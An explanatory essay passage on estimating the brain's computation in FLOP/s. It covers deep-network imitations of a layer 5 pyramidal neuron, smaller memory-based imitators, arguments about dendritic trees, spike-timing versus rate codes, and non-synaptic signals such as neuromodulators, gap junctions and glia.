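Here n₁ is the number of active synapses on the first thin branch, a₁ is that branch's influence on the soma, and k is the number of branches, several dozen in this cell. The function s is S-shaped, so a branch's effect is small when few of its synapses are active, rises steeply as more become active, and then levels off. The function g converts the total into a firing rate. Each branch acts like one artificial unit, and the soma acts like another that receives their outputs.

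According to Carlsmith, this two-layer network explained 94% of the variance in the simulated cell's responses, while a single layer explained 82%. The second layer therefore removed two thirds of the unexplained variance. Experimenters later found a similar pattern when they stimulated pairs of points on thin dendrites in rat brain slices. Nearby inputs on one branch combined along an S-shaped curve, while inputs on different branches simply added up.

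The advantage of a second layer may be smaller with realistic input. Carlsmith also lists a 2018 study in which Ujfalussy and colleagues simulated a neuron from cortical layer 2/3 receiving inputs like those in a living brain. Adding up the inputs and applying a single nonlinear function to the total predicted the neuron's voltage with over 90% accuracy.

On this evidence, dendrites would add a few dozen simple functions to a sum over thousands of synapses. But Poirazi and colleagues predicted firing rates, which are averages over time and easier to predict than individual spikes.

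### Seven layers for a neuron in the cortex

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2020; published in *Neuron* in 2021), Beniaguev, Segev and London tried to predict a neuron's output to the millisecond. They started with a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron with 100 synapses. A network with one hidden unit predicted the neuron's spikes almost perfectly from the last 80 ms of input. The network's learned weights shrank exponentially for earlier inputs, so Beniaguev and colleagues could work out the neuron's membrane time constant from them.

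They then used a compartmental model of a layer 5 pyramidal neuron from a rat. Its 639 compartments each contained up to 12 kinds of ion channel, and the apical dendrite could produce calcium spikes. Every compartment had one excitatory and one inhibitory input, for a total of 1,278. The inputs fired at random, at rates that rose and fell over periods from 10 ms to a second. Together they delivered as many spikes as 8,000 excitatory synapses firing at 1 Hz and 2,000 inhibitory ones firing at 4 Hz, and the cell fired about once a second.

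The network that worked was a temporal convolutional network with seven layers of 128 units. Each unit in the first layer receives all 1,278 inputs over the last few tens of milliseconds, and each unit in a later layer receives the recent outputs of the whole layer below. The network reuses the same weights every millisecond. It outputs a predicted voltage at the soma and a score for how likely a spike is. *In the Spotlight*, a news page of ELSC, the Jerusalem brain research centre where the three work, gives the network's size as 600 to 900 artificial units.

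The predicted voltage explained 94.6% of the variance. Beniaguev and colleagues measured spike prediction by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a millisecond with a spike gets a higher score than one without. Their network reached 0.9911, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is less precise than it sounds, because spikes are rare. In an average second, 999 milliseconds have no spike, and about nine of them would score higher than the one that does. Many of these errors may be harmless, since a prediction that is one millisecond late also counts as wrong.

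Beniaguev and colleagues suspected that NMDA receptors, whose current depends on the local voltage, made the neuron hard to imitate. When they removed the NMDA current and increased the input to keep the neuron firing at the same rate, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough to imitate it (AUC 0.9913). With the NMDA current, a network of that size reached only 0.9769, or about 23 misplaced milliseconds per second instead of nine. The number of layers the network needs therefore depends on whether an AUC of 0.977 is good enough, and nobody knows how accurate a model must be to do the neuron's job in the brain.

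The NMDA current also changed which inputs the trained network relied on. With the current, some units responded mainly to synapses on the apical tuft, whereas without it the network gave those synapses almost no weight, although the dendrite still produced occasional calcium spikes. In a separate test, a single layer of four units was enough to imitate one branch with nine NMDA synapses. The difficulty of imitating the whole neuron therefore seems to come from combining many such branches.

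### From one network to 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s

Carlsmith worked out how much arithmetic the seven-layer network takes. He counted multiply-accumulates, each of which is one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs. For every millisecond of simulated time:

First layer: 1,278 inputs × 35 ms × 128 units = 5.7 million

Other six layers: 6 × 128 inputs × 35 ms × 128 units = 3.4 million

The total is about 9 million, which he rounded to 10 million. That gives

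10⁷ × 2 FLOPs × 1,000 ms = 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per neuron

2 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹¹ neurons = 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for the brain

Beniaguev told him that the estimate looked about right. It is twice Carlsmith's energy-based bound of 10²¹ FLOP/s.

The simulated neuron receives about 16,000 synaptic events a second, so the network uses over a million FLOPs per event. Carlsmith's upper figure was 100 FLOPs per synaptic event.

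The total is higher partly because it treats every neuron as a layer 5 pyramidal cell, one of the largest types in the brain. Counting only the 16 billion neurons in the cortex, which excludes the small granule cells of the cerebellum, gives 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s, but many cortical neurons are also smaller than layer 5 pyramidal cells.

The amount of computation also depends little on the number of layers. The one-layer network that reached 0.9769 took 43 ms of input, so it needed 1,278 × 43 × 128 = 7 million multiply-accumulates per millisecond, about three quarters as many as the seven-layer network. Most of the arithmetic in both networks connects every input, at each recent millisecond, to 128 units. The NMDA current made the neuron harder to predict, but it accounts for only a small part of the 2 × 10²¹.

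### Does a neuron compute as much as its imitator?

Many readers took the experiment as evidence that brains are more powerful than previously assumed. St Jules (2021), in *It takes 5 layers and 1000 artificial neurons to simulate a single biological neuron*, inferred that comparisons with artificial networks had probably underestimated the computing power of animal brains. Beniaguev and colleagues also suggested that networks in the cortex may be more powerful than one would expect from their wiring.

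Their first experiment is a reason for caution about measuring a neuron's computation by the size of the network that imitates it, because we know how much computation an integrate-and-fire neuron takes. The network that imitated it had 100 × 80 = 8,000 weights, so it needed 16,000 FLOPs per millisecond. Simulating the neuron directly takes about 5 to 13 FLOPs per millisecond, by a count from Izhikevich that Carlsmith cites. The network's size therefore overstates the neuron's computation by a factor of more than 1,000. The network needs more computation because it has no memory. A neuron stores the effect of past inputs in its voltage, while the network has to process the last 80 ms of input again at every step. The seven-layer network also has to reprocess past input at every step.

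Beniaguev and colleagues call the size of their network an upper bound. A smaller network might predict the neuron's output equally well, but training may fail to find it, and they tried only two kinds of network. They published their data so that others could look for smaller networks.

This figure is an upper bound on the computation needed to imitate the compartmental model, but not necessarily a real neuron. The neuroscientist Shaul Druckmann told Carlsmith that it isn't obvious that models of this kind capture what a neuron does. If the model leaves out something important, the true figure could be higher. The random inputs could also skew the figure. In a living brain, related inputs may arrive together on the same branch and interact more strongly than random ones, or the neuron may receive only a narrow range of patterns that a simple model handles well.

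Millisecond accuracy may also be more than the task requires. In a 2014 experiment listed by Carlsmith, Naud and colleagues used a two-compartment model to predict the spikes of real layer 5 neurons in slices. The coincidence rate between predicted and real spikes was 50%, or 72% after allowing for the neurons' own variability. Those figures imply that when a neuron received the same input twice, its spikes matched only about 70% of the time. The compartmental model used to train the network gives the same output every time, so the network can learn to predict details that a real neuron wouldn't repeat.

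Even if a network imitated a neuron perfectly, that would not show that the neuron can do everything the network can. Carlsmith notes that a hurricane can't do a supercomputer's work, even though it takes a supercomputer to predict one. A network with 10 million adjustable weights can learn an enormous variety of functions, while a layer 5 neuron can probably adjust only its synapses, perhaps 10,000 of them. Similarly, in Beniaguev and colleagues' comparison, learning could change only the network's first layer. The deeper layers would stay fixed because they represent the cell's biophysics.

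As a direct test, they proposed teaching a neuron something that a seven-layer network can learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Carlsmith agrees that success would be very strong evidence that neurons can do more than simple models allow, but his adviser Paul Christiano was very sceptical that a single cortical neuron could learn such a task. *Perceptron Learning and Classification in a Modeled Cortical Pyramidal Cell* (2020) points out that it was still unclear how far real neurons can learn even in the way a single artificial unit does.

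### A smaller imitator with a memory

Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, used the data that Beniaguev and colleagues had published and gave the imitator a memory. Their model, called ELM, keeps 10 to 20 numbers that fade over time, much as a neuron's voltage and calcium levels do. At each step every number m changes according to

m(t) = κ m(t − 1) + λ(1 − κ)Δm, with κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

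Here Δt is the time-step, τ sets how quickly the memory fades, and λ is a constant that allows larger updates. With τ = 25 ms and steps of 1 ms, a memory loses about 4% of its value per step. A small network with one hidden layer computes the update Δm from the current inputs and the existing memories.

ELM needed 53,000 parameters to exceed an AUC of 0.991, compared with about 10 million for the seven-layer network. An LSTM, an older and widely used type of network with memory, needed 266,000.

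Spieler and colleagues then reduced the model further by using the shape of the dendrite. In the data, inputs with neighbouring numbers usually lie on the same branch, so their Branch-ELM adds up the inputs within each of 45 branches and passes only the 45 totals to the small network. The smallest version they report has 15 memories and 5,329 parameters.

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per millisecond, which gives an approximate cost for each imitator.

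| Imitator | Parameters | AUC | Approximate FLOP/s per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 1,280 | 0.912 | 3 × 10⁶ |
| Seven-layer network | about 10 million | 0.991 | 2 × 10¹⁰ |
| LSTM | 266,000 | at least 0.991 | 5 × 10⁸ |
| ELM | 53,000 | at least 0.991 | 10⁸ |
| Branch-ELM | 8,104 | at least 0.991 | 2 × 10⁷ |
| Smallest Branch-ELM | 5,329 | 0.9915 | 10⁷ |

Using the smallest Branch-ELM would reduce the estimate for 10¹¹ neurons from 2 × 10²¹ to about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s with no loss of accuracy.

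The figure could go lower still. Of the 5,329 parameters, 2,925 are synaptic weights, and all the synapses have the same time constant of 5 ms. A program can therefore keep one running total for each branch and update it only when a spike arrives, the shortcut described earlier for synaptic currents. The remaining 2,400 or so parameters take about 5 million FLOP/s. That is around 300 FLOPs per synaptic event, three times Carlsmith's upper figure for a synapse. At 5 million FLOP/s each, the 16 billion neurons in the cortex would take 8 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is within his overall range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷.

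The neuron is still more complex than the integrate-and-fire model, which did much worse on the same data, with about 88 misplaced milliseconds a second. Accuracy also fell significantly when Spieler and colleagues removed the hidden layer, so the inputs must interact in a nonlinear way. But the model didn't need nonlinear interaction within a branch, and adding a nonlinear function to the output of each branch made the predictions slightly worse.

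The reduction depends on knowing the layout of the dendrite, since the predictions got worse when Spieler and colleagues ignored the order of the inputs. They also caution that the size of the model depends on how close a fit is required, and that real neurons don't imitate other neurons. Even so, a reduction this large on the same data is strong evidence that the 2 × 10²¹ figure mostly reflects the inefficiency of one kind of network.

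### Comparing human and rat neurons

The size of the network needed to imitate a neuron may be more useful for comparing neurons than for counting their operations. In comments published by Medical Xpress (2021), Idan Segev suggested that researchers could compare the processing power of a mouse neuron with that of a human one by how many layers each needs, for example if one needed seven and the other nine. Using the same kind of network for both cells would cancel out some of the network's inefficiency.

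It isn't clear whether a human or a rat neuron would need the larger network. Human pyramidal neurons can be larger and combine signals from more branches, and their calcium spikes shrink as the input grows, which may be hard for a simple network to reproduce. But NMDA currents made the rat neuron hard to imitate, and Testa-Silva and colleagues found that human dendrites produce NMDA spikes less readily. The result would also depend on the quality of the two compartmental models. If one model included more kinds of ion channel because more experiments had been done on that species, its neuron could look more complex for that reason alone.

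### The tree-structure argument

The success of Branch-ELM fits an argument that Carlsmith credits to Dario Amodei, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy and now head of the AI company Anthropic. Many models of dendrites apply nonlinear functions to sums of a neuron's inputs. Because dendrites form a tree, each input enters at one place and flows towards the soma, so there can't be more of these functions than inputs, which limits how much arithmetic they can add.

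Take a point neuron with 1,000 inputs, and allow 1 FLOP per addition and 10 for a nonlinear function:

1,000 + 10 = 1,010 FLOPs

Now divide the inputs among ten dendritic subunits of 100 inputs each:

Dendrites: 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOPs

Soma: 10 + 10 = 20 FLOPs

Total: 1,120 FLOPs

The dendrites add 11%. In the most extreme case, each input would have its own subunit. There would be nothing to add within a subunit, so the total would be 1,000 × 10 FLOPs for the subunits plus 1,010 at the soma, or 11,010 FLOPs, about 11 times the total for the point neuron. Ten FLOPs is a generous allowance for the function, since the most common one in artificial networks, which replaces negative sums with zero, takes about one.

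The limit would disappear if every subunit could receive every input, since ten subunits with 1,000 inputs each would need 10,000 additions. The first layer of the seven-layer network is built this way, with each of its 128 units connected to every input, but a real branch receives input only from the synapses on it.

Several of the experts Carlsmith spoke to found the argument persuasive, but Druckmann did not. Its weak points are biological. Spikes that travel back from the soma carry information up the dendritic tree, opposite to the direction the argument assumes, and a voltage change in one branch can spread into another. The argument also assumes that each nonlinear function takes few FLOPs to compute. If a branch needs a set of differential equations instead of a single S-shaped curve, it could take far more than 10 FLOPs.

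### When the dendrites cost more than the synapses

Carlsmith points out a more basic problem with the comparison above: it assumes that a program processes all 1,000 inputs at every time-step, but his estimate for the brain counts a synapse only when a spike arrives. At an average rate of 1 Hz, 1,000 synapses together receive one spike per millisecond, so adding up the input takes about 1 FLOP per millisecond instead of 1,000. If the program still has to recompute every subunit each millisecond, the dendrites account for most of the computation.

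With the same allowances as before, and a soma that the program updates every millisecond, the costs per second are:

| Dendritic subunits | Synaptic events | Subunits | Soma | Total FLOP/s | Compared with a point neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 1× |
| 10 | 1,000 | 110,000 | 10,000 | 121,000 | 11× |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,100,000 | 10,000 | 1,111,000 | 101× |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 11,000,000 | 10,000 | 11,011,000 | 1,001× |

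(Each subunit costs 11 FLOPs per step, 10 for its function and 1 to add its output at the soma.)

With 100 subunits per neuron, the total for 86 billion neurons would be about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range. With 1,000, it would be about 10¹⁸. The tree-structure argument therefore holds for a program that updates everything at every step, but adding dendrites to an estimate based on spikes could still increase it substantially.

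Using fewer subunits or updating them less often could reduce the computation. Many models use far fewer than 100 subunits. Several experts told Carlsmith that a small number would probably be enough, and one remembered an estimate of about five. The program might also recompute a subunit only when one of its synapses receives a spike. At 1,000 spikes a second, that would take 11,000 FLOP/s, which doubles the computation for the point neuron however many subunits there are. Whether updating only at spikes is accurate enough depends on what happens between them. A branch whose voltage simply decays is easy to predict, but an NMDA current can last 50 to 150 ms and interacts with the voltage throughout.

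Branch-ELM is an example of the computationally demanding case. It updates all its memories every millisecond, and these updates account for nearly all of the 5 million FLOP/s that remain after the shortcut for synapses. Larger time steps may be enough, but the accuracy it achieves is for steps of 1 ms.

### Dendrites in artificial networks

If dendrites make a neuron more powerful, artificial networks might benefit from them too. Jones and Kording (2020), in *Can Single Neurons Solve MNIST?*, built an artificial neuron shaped like a dendritic tree. It combines the pixels of a picture in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one number is left. Each combination is a weighted sum followed by a simple nonlinear function. For a picture with 1,024 pixels, the tree has 2,047 parameters, about twice as many as a single artificial unit.

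They tested it on seven collections of pictures, including handwritten digits (MNIST) and photographs of objects (CIFAR-10). From each collection they picked the two classes hardest for a linear classifier to separate, such as the digits 3 and 5, so guessing would be right half the time. They compared the tree with a linear classifier, which stood in for a point neuron, and with an ordinary two-layer network that had the same number of parameters as the tree. They also tried neurons with 32 copies of the tree, all receiving the same picture.

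| Pictures | Linear classifier | One tree | Two-layer network, same size as one tree | 32 trees | Two-layer network, same size as 32 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 87.5% | 92.2% | 95.5% | 96.4% | 97.0% |
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 67.5% | 79.0% | 82.6% | 83.0% | 82.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 51.9% | 58.1% | 61.2% | 60.4% | 77.9% |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 52.5% | 56.1% | 55.9% | 57.8% | 56.5% |

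One tree did better than the linear classifier on six of the seven collections. Thirty-two copies together came close to the ordinary network on most of them, though not on house numbers. Jones and Kording concluded that common neuron models may severely underestimate what a neuron can compute.

The comparison may overstate the tree's advantage over the linear classifier, because the linear classifier may have been poorly trained. Jones and Kording divided their training pictures into ten separate sets, which left roughly 1,000 pictures of the two digits for each trial. The method they used for the linear classifier has to estimate how all the pixels vary together, and it can do this badly when there are about as many pixels as pictures. The 32 copies are also more than is typical in real neurons, since Jones and Kording cite evidence that an axon typically makes about four synapses on the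 same target neuron.

The result shows that a tree with little more arithmetic than a point neuron can learn functions that no weighted sum can. That supports Amodei's argument about the amount of computation as much as the idea that neurons are powerful. The result falls well short of the test that Beniaguev and colleagues proposed, because telling two digits apart is much easier than recognising all ten, and because a computer trained the tree with a method that a real neuron may not be able to use.

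*Backpropagation Neural Tree* (2022) later replaced the regular pairs with randomly branching trees, which are closer to real dendrites. Spieler and colleagues trained ELM on tasks that require a long memory. In one, the program is given two spoken digits and has to output their sum. ELM did this better than an LSTM with five times as many parameters, and Branch-ELM performed about as well as ELM with about a third of the parameters. In another, Pathfinder-X, the program receives a picture of about 16,000 pixels, one pixel at a time, and has to determine whether a path connects two dots. A single ELM neuron was right 77% of the time, while an LSTM of similar size and two larger transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) did no better than guessing.

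Much of this success probably comes from ELM's memory. For Pathfinder-X, Spieler and colleagues gave it 150 memories, some lasting up to 20,000 steps, while 15 to 20 much shorter ones were enough to imitate the layer 5 neuron. They warn against drawing conclusions about real neurons from these tasks. Networks designed for long sequences did much better. One called Mega, with about 600,000 parameters, reached 98% on Pathfinder-X. In classifying ordinary pictures pixel by pixel, Mega was right 90% of the time and ELM 50%.

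The advantage is harder to find in larger networks trained on ordinary images. The branched units that Wu and colleagues tested on ImageNet mainly reduced communication between units, which an estimate in FLOP/s doesn't include.

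## Spike timing, chemical signals and recurrent wiring

Beniaguev and colleagues judged their imitation neuron by whether it put each spike in the right millisecond. That precision matters only if other neurons respond to millisecond differences in timing. If they respond only to how often a neuron fires, a coarser model would be enough. Neuroscientists have argued for decades about which is true, and the answer affects how short a simulation's time-steps must be.

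### Rates and times

A rate code conveys information only through the number of spikes in some period. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) defines the rate as the number of spikes in a window divided by the window's length. In a timing code, the times of the spikes also matter. *Neuronal Spike Trains as Functional-Analytic Distributions* (2026) notes that a 2 ms delay in a spike is noise under a rate code but part of the signal under a timing code.

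In 100 ms, each code can carry at most log₂ N bits, where N is the number of patterns a neuron could produce with that code. It reaches this maximum when the patterns are equally likely.

| Most spikes allowed in 100 ms | Spike count only | Timing to 10 ms | Timing to 1 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 patterns, 1 bit | 11 patterns, 3.5 bits | 101 patterns, 6.7 bits |
| 10 | 11 patterns, 3.5 bits | 1,024 patterns, 10 bits | 1.9 × 10¹³ patterns, 44 bits |

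(The timing columns allow one spike per interval. A refractory period of 2 ms rules out some of the patterns in the last cell, which costs between 1 and 2 bits.)

The advantage of timing is much smaller at the low firing rates of the cortex. A neuron that averages 1 Hz fires in only about one in ten of these windows. Whether it fires at all then carries

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 = 0.47 bits

and knowing the time to 1 ms adds 0.1 × log₂ 100 = 0.66 bits, for a total of 1.1.

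Both codes have practical drawbacks. A group of neurons can convey a rate quickly, but *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron* (2026) points out that this takes more memory in an artificial network. The paper instead lets each unit fire at most once and uses the time of that spike, as in the first row of the table. This saves energy but requires every spike to come at the right time.

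### How precisely a neuron can fire

Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, tested how precisely a neuron repeats the timing of its spikes when given the same input. They used drugs to block the synapses in living slices of rat cortex, then injected the same current into a neuron's soma about 25 times. When the current was constant, the first spike came at almost the same moment each time, with a standard deviation of 0.62 ms. By the end of the 0.9-second pulse, the standard deviation had grown to 31 ms.

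They then added the same random fluctuations, resembling synaptic input, on every trial. The spikes now stayed aligned across trials until the end. All ten cells could fire nearly all their spikes in clusters with a standard deviation below 1 ms.

The difference comes from how steeply the voltage crosses the threshold. If noise shifts the voltage by σ, it shifts the time of the spike by roughly

δt = σ / (dV/dt)

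With 0.5 mV of noise, the timing error is 10 ms if the voltage rises at 0.05 mV per ms, and 0.5 ms if it rises at 1 mV per ms. The voltage approaches the threshold slowly under constant current and steeply under fluctuating current. As expected, the spikes became less precise when Mainen and Sejnowski slowed the fluctuations.

The experiment shows that the spike-generating machinery adds little noise. But the experiment bypassed the synapses, where neurotransmitter release is partly random, and Mainen and Sejnowski did not claim that the brain uses the precision they found.

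Barn owls use precise timing to locate their prey. A sound from the left reaches the left ear slightly before the right. Carlsmith cites recordings in which neurons in the owl's auditory system changed their firing rates when this difference in arrival time changed by less than 10 microseconds, about a hundredth of the duration of a spike. These neurons combine timing and rate codes by converting a difference in timing into a firing rate.

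A simulation with steps of 10 microseconds would need 100 times as many steps as one with steps of 1 ms. But a program could store each spike's arrival time as a number and subtract one from another in a single operation. The owl's neurons may also get their precision by averaging. If 100 inputs have independent errors of 100 microseconds each, their average has an error of 100/√100 = 10 microseconds. So the owl is weak evidence that a simulation of the whole brain needs such short steps.

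### What one extra spike does to the cortex

The network around a neuron may be imprecise even if the neuron itself is precise. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, investigated what happens when one neuron fires one extra spike. If the disturbance fades, the network can repeat its activity exactly, but if it grows, a single random event is enough to change the timing of spikes throughout the network.

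They injected tiny pulses of current into 40 neurons in the whisker area of the cortex of anaesthetised rats and measured how much each pulse changed the chance of a spike. The calculation has three steps:

1. Each picocoulomb of charge raised the chance of a spike within 5 ms by 0.061.

2. A spike from one connected neuron delivers about 0.31 picocoulombs, so it raises the chance by 0.019.

3. A neuron connects to about 1,500 others, so one extra spike causes 1,500 × 0.019 ≈ 28 more, give or take 13.

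At that rate, five rounds would produce 28⁵, or about 17 million, extra spikes. But the growth stops because the disturbance also reaches inhibitory neurons, and the extra inhibition cancels the extra excitation. The network still fires at about the same overall rate, but the disturbance changes which neurons fire and when.

In a second set of experiments, the team triggered single spikes in one neuron and recorded from its neighbours with 16 electrodes. The calculation predicted that nearby neurons would briefly fire 0.04 to 0.08 Hz faster. The measured increase was 0.03 to 0.065 Hz, a good match for a prediction with so many uncertain inputs.

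London and colleagues estimated that this amplification adds random voltage changes of 2.2 to 4.5 mV to each neuron. A spike can be precise to 1 ms only if the voltage rises well above this noise within 1 ms, by the same reasoning as in the formula for δt. They searched their recordings for rises of twice the noise, or 4.4 to 9 mV, within that time and found about one per neuron every 10,000 seconds, or roughly three hours. Even at Lennie's average of 0.16 Hz, a neuron fires 1,600 spikes in 10,000 seconds. Rises steep enough for a precision of 5 ms occurred less than once every 100 seconds.

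They took the large effect of one spike as evidence against the idea that every spike matters. Many different disturbances lead to the same kind of scrambled activity, so the later activity can't preserve a record of which spike came first. A brain that has to work reliably under these conditions would do better to use firing rates.

### Reconciling the two sides

The anaesthetic is one reason to doubt that this result applies to a working brain. London and colleagues thought it had little effect on the 28 extra spikes but accepted that steep rises in voltage might be more common in awake animals. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (*Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, 2015) recorded from the same part of the cortex in mice that were using their whiskers. More than 70% of the spikes fell within millisecond-scale periods after a whisker touched something.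 The number of spikes per touch varied less than it would if firing were random, and often as little as is mathematically possible.

Layer 4 receives signals from the senses, so it may be unusually precise. But strong input could also restore precise timing in a noisy network. In *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* (2019), Nolte, Reimann and colleagues simulated a piece of rat cortex in detail. Random neurotransmitter release made its activity diverge rapidly from one run to the next, much as London and colleagues would expect. Yet even weak input from the thalamus, the structure that relays most sensory signals to the cortex, briefly made spike times reliable. *On the Contraction of Excitable Systems* (2025) gives a general condition for this. If the input erases the effects of small differences in a system's starting state, spike times repeat and can carry a signal; otherwise, only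 the firing rate is dependable.

Variation between trials is also hard to interpret, because experimenters may be timing spikes against the wrong clock. *Conversion of Phase Information into a Spike-Count Code by Bursting Neurons* cites experiments in which noise in the stimulus quickly destroyed the information in spike times measured by an external clock, but destroyed little of it when the same spikes were timed against the brain's own electrical rhythms.

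Precise spike times aren't always necessary, even in a network that uses spikes to compute. In a simulated network described in *Causal Inference and Explaining Away in a Spiking Network*, a little noise shifted the spikes noticeably but barely affected the accuracy of the result. Thirty times as much noise produced a very different pattern of spikes but only a modest loss of accuracy. Rodents can nevertheless detect the stimulation of a single neuron in the whisker area, according to an experiment cited in *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks*. However, the experimenters made that neuron fire a rapid train of spikes, so the rodents may have responded to its higher firing rate.

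Carlsmith guesses that firing rates are enough in many contexts but not all. This dispute has a limited effect on estimates in FLOP/s. If a hundred neurons fire within a few milliseconds of a touch, the event can be described as a hundred precise spikes or as a sudden jump in the group's firing rate. Either way, a simulation needs steps of about a millisecond, and the number of synaptic events is the same. Under a rate code, though, the simulation doesn't have to reproduce each neuron's spikes exactly, so a simpler model of the neuron may be enough.

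### Signals that a wiring diagram leaves out

The estimates so far treat the brain as neurons connected by weighted synapses. The table lists what they leave out. Most figures in the last four rows come from Carlsmith's survey.

| Feature | Speed | Spatial precision | How common | Effect on an estimate in FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conduction delays | under 1 ms to about 200 ms | one branch of an axon | every spike | small; takes memory |
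| Feedback loops | as little as 10 ms between visual areas | one synapse | throughout the cortex | already in the count of synaptic events |
| Neuromodulators | hundreds of ms to minutes | mostly groups of cells | widespread, but cells release some of them rarely | probably small |
| Gap junctions | a fraction of a millisecond | two cells | rarer than chemical synapses, but always active | possibly large |
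| Glia | about 100 ms to many seconds | from one synapse to a network of cells | about one glial cell per neuron | probably less than double |
| Electric fields | uncertain | groups of cells | uncertain | probably small |

**Delays** take almost no arithmetic to simulate, because a program can put each spike in a queue and deliver it when it is due. But every connection then has a delay as well as a weight, and modelers have to measure or learn both. A model of the owl's hearing with perfect weights but the wrong delays would misjudge the direction of a sound.

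**Neuromodulators** are chemicals that change how groups of neurons respond, rather than passing a signal to a single cell. They include many neuropeptides, which are larger than ordinary neurotransmitters and can diffuse hundreds of micrometres. A neuron may need to spike about 400 times to release a single packet of neuropeptide. Carlsmith quotes a review that calls peptides "public announcements" from one population of neurons to another.

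A rough calculation gives an idea of the cost. Suppose that there are 100 such chemicals and that each neuron adjusts its behaviour to the local level of each one once a second, at 2 FLOPs per adjustment. For 86 billion neurons, that is

86 × 10⁹ × 100 × 2 = 1.7 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

Simulating how the chemicals spread adds little computation. A brain of 1.2 litres divides into 1.2 billion cubes 100 micrometres wide, and at 10 FLOPs per chemical per second in each cube, the simulation takes about 10¹² FLOP/s. The total is about 2% of Carlsmith's central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. It would be higher if the chemicals acted differently on every synapse, since one FLOP per second at each synapse comes to 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

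Finding the right model is the larger problem, because the same neurons with the same connections can produce quite different activity when the mixture of chemicals changes. A complete map of the synapses therefore wouldn't be enough to predict what a circuit does.

**Gap junctions** are channels that connect two cells directly and let electrical current flow both ways. Unlike ordinary synapses, they pass on small changes in voltage as well as spikes. The neuroscientist Chris Eliasmith told Carlsmith that one can model a gap junction as a connection that updates at every time-step. With steps of 1 ms, one gap junction needs as many updates as 1,000 synapses that each receive one spike a second. If the brain has 10¹⁴ synapses firing at that rate, 10¹¹ gap junctions, or little more than one per neuron, would double the number of updates. Carlsmith still expects gap junctions to add little,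 mainly because neuroscientists treat them as minor.

Gap junctions were thought mainly to synchronise neurons, which seems a simple job. *Gap junctions desynchronize a neural circuit to stabilize insect flight* (Hürkey, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where they do the opposite. In a fruit fly, five neurons drive the muscle that pulls the wings down. They all fire at the same rate, but they take turns. When the researchers suppressed the gene for the gap junctions, the neurons kept their rates but no longer fired in order. When they strengthened the gap junctions instead, the neurons fired together. So weak connections spread the spikes out and strong ones synchronise them, though the result also depends on the ion channels in the cells. Modelling this takes little arithmetic for five neurons, but a model that assumed gap junctions synchronise neurons would have wrongly predicted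 that the five fire together.

**Glia** support and feed neurons, and some also take part in signalling. The best evidence is for astrocytes, star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses. In zebrafish, signals that the fish's actions are failing build up in astrocytes, which then trigger a change in its behaviour. Some astrocytes respond to a neuron's activity in about 120 ms, though many of their signals take seconds.

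If a glial cell took as much computation as a neuron, glia would about double the part of an estimate that depends on the number of cells. A non-neuronal cell in the human brain uses only about 3% as much energy as a neuron, which suggests that glia need less computation. However, one human astrocyte may cover about two million synapses. If a model had to track astrocyte activity at each of the brain's 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses ten times a second, that alone would take 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, at 1 FLOP per update.

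**Electric fields** from active neurons can influence neighbouring neurons without contact. In one experiment on brain tissue, a wave of activity crossed a complete cut, which ruled out synapses and gap junctions as the route. The effect on a neuron's voltage is small, less than 0.5 mV in some measurements, compared with about 15 mV between rest and the firing threshold. Researchers don't yet know whether this effect matters in a healthy brain. Calculating the field at every point in the tissue could take a lot of computation, but a field that affects many cells alike might need only one value per group of cells.

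### Feedback in vision

The speed of the animal-recognition task suggested that a signal passes through the visual system in a few successive stages. But according to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every forward connection in the ventral stream, the series of cortical areas that recognises objects, is accompanied by at least one connection that leads back to an earlier area or links neurons within an area.

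These loops allow the brain to use the same neurons more than once for one picture. A simple recurrent network updates its state h by

h(t + 1) = f(Wx + Uh(t))

where x is the picture, W holds the forward weights, U holds the weights of the loops, and f is a simple nonlinear function. Each update uses the result of the one before, so the number of processing steps grows with time while the number of weights stays the same.

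Suppose a network has four layers with 10 million weights each and the signal goes through all of them five times. The computer performs 200 million multiplications and additions but stores only 40 million weights. A network without loops would need 20 layers and 200 million weights to perform as many steps. Recurrence therefore reduces the memory a computer needs, or the number of neurons a brain needs, but not the amount of arithmetic.

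Many pictures don't seem to need the extra rounds of processing. *Beyond core object recognition* reports that a single forward sweep is largely enough to recognise an object despite changes in its position, size or orientation, but that an object partly hidden behind another is thought to need more. *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* notes that the responses of neurons at the end of the ventral stream keep changing while an animal looks at a still picture. This suggests that processing continues after the first sweep.

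Kar, Kubilius and colleagues (2019) measured the extra time in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical to the ventral stream's execution of core object recognition behavior*. They found hundreds of pictures that monkeys and people recognised easily but that artificial networks without loops got wrong. They then recorded from neurons at the end of the ventral stream in monkeys. For these pictures, the object could be identified from the neurons' activity about 30 ms later than for control pictures that the monkeys recognised equally well.

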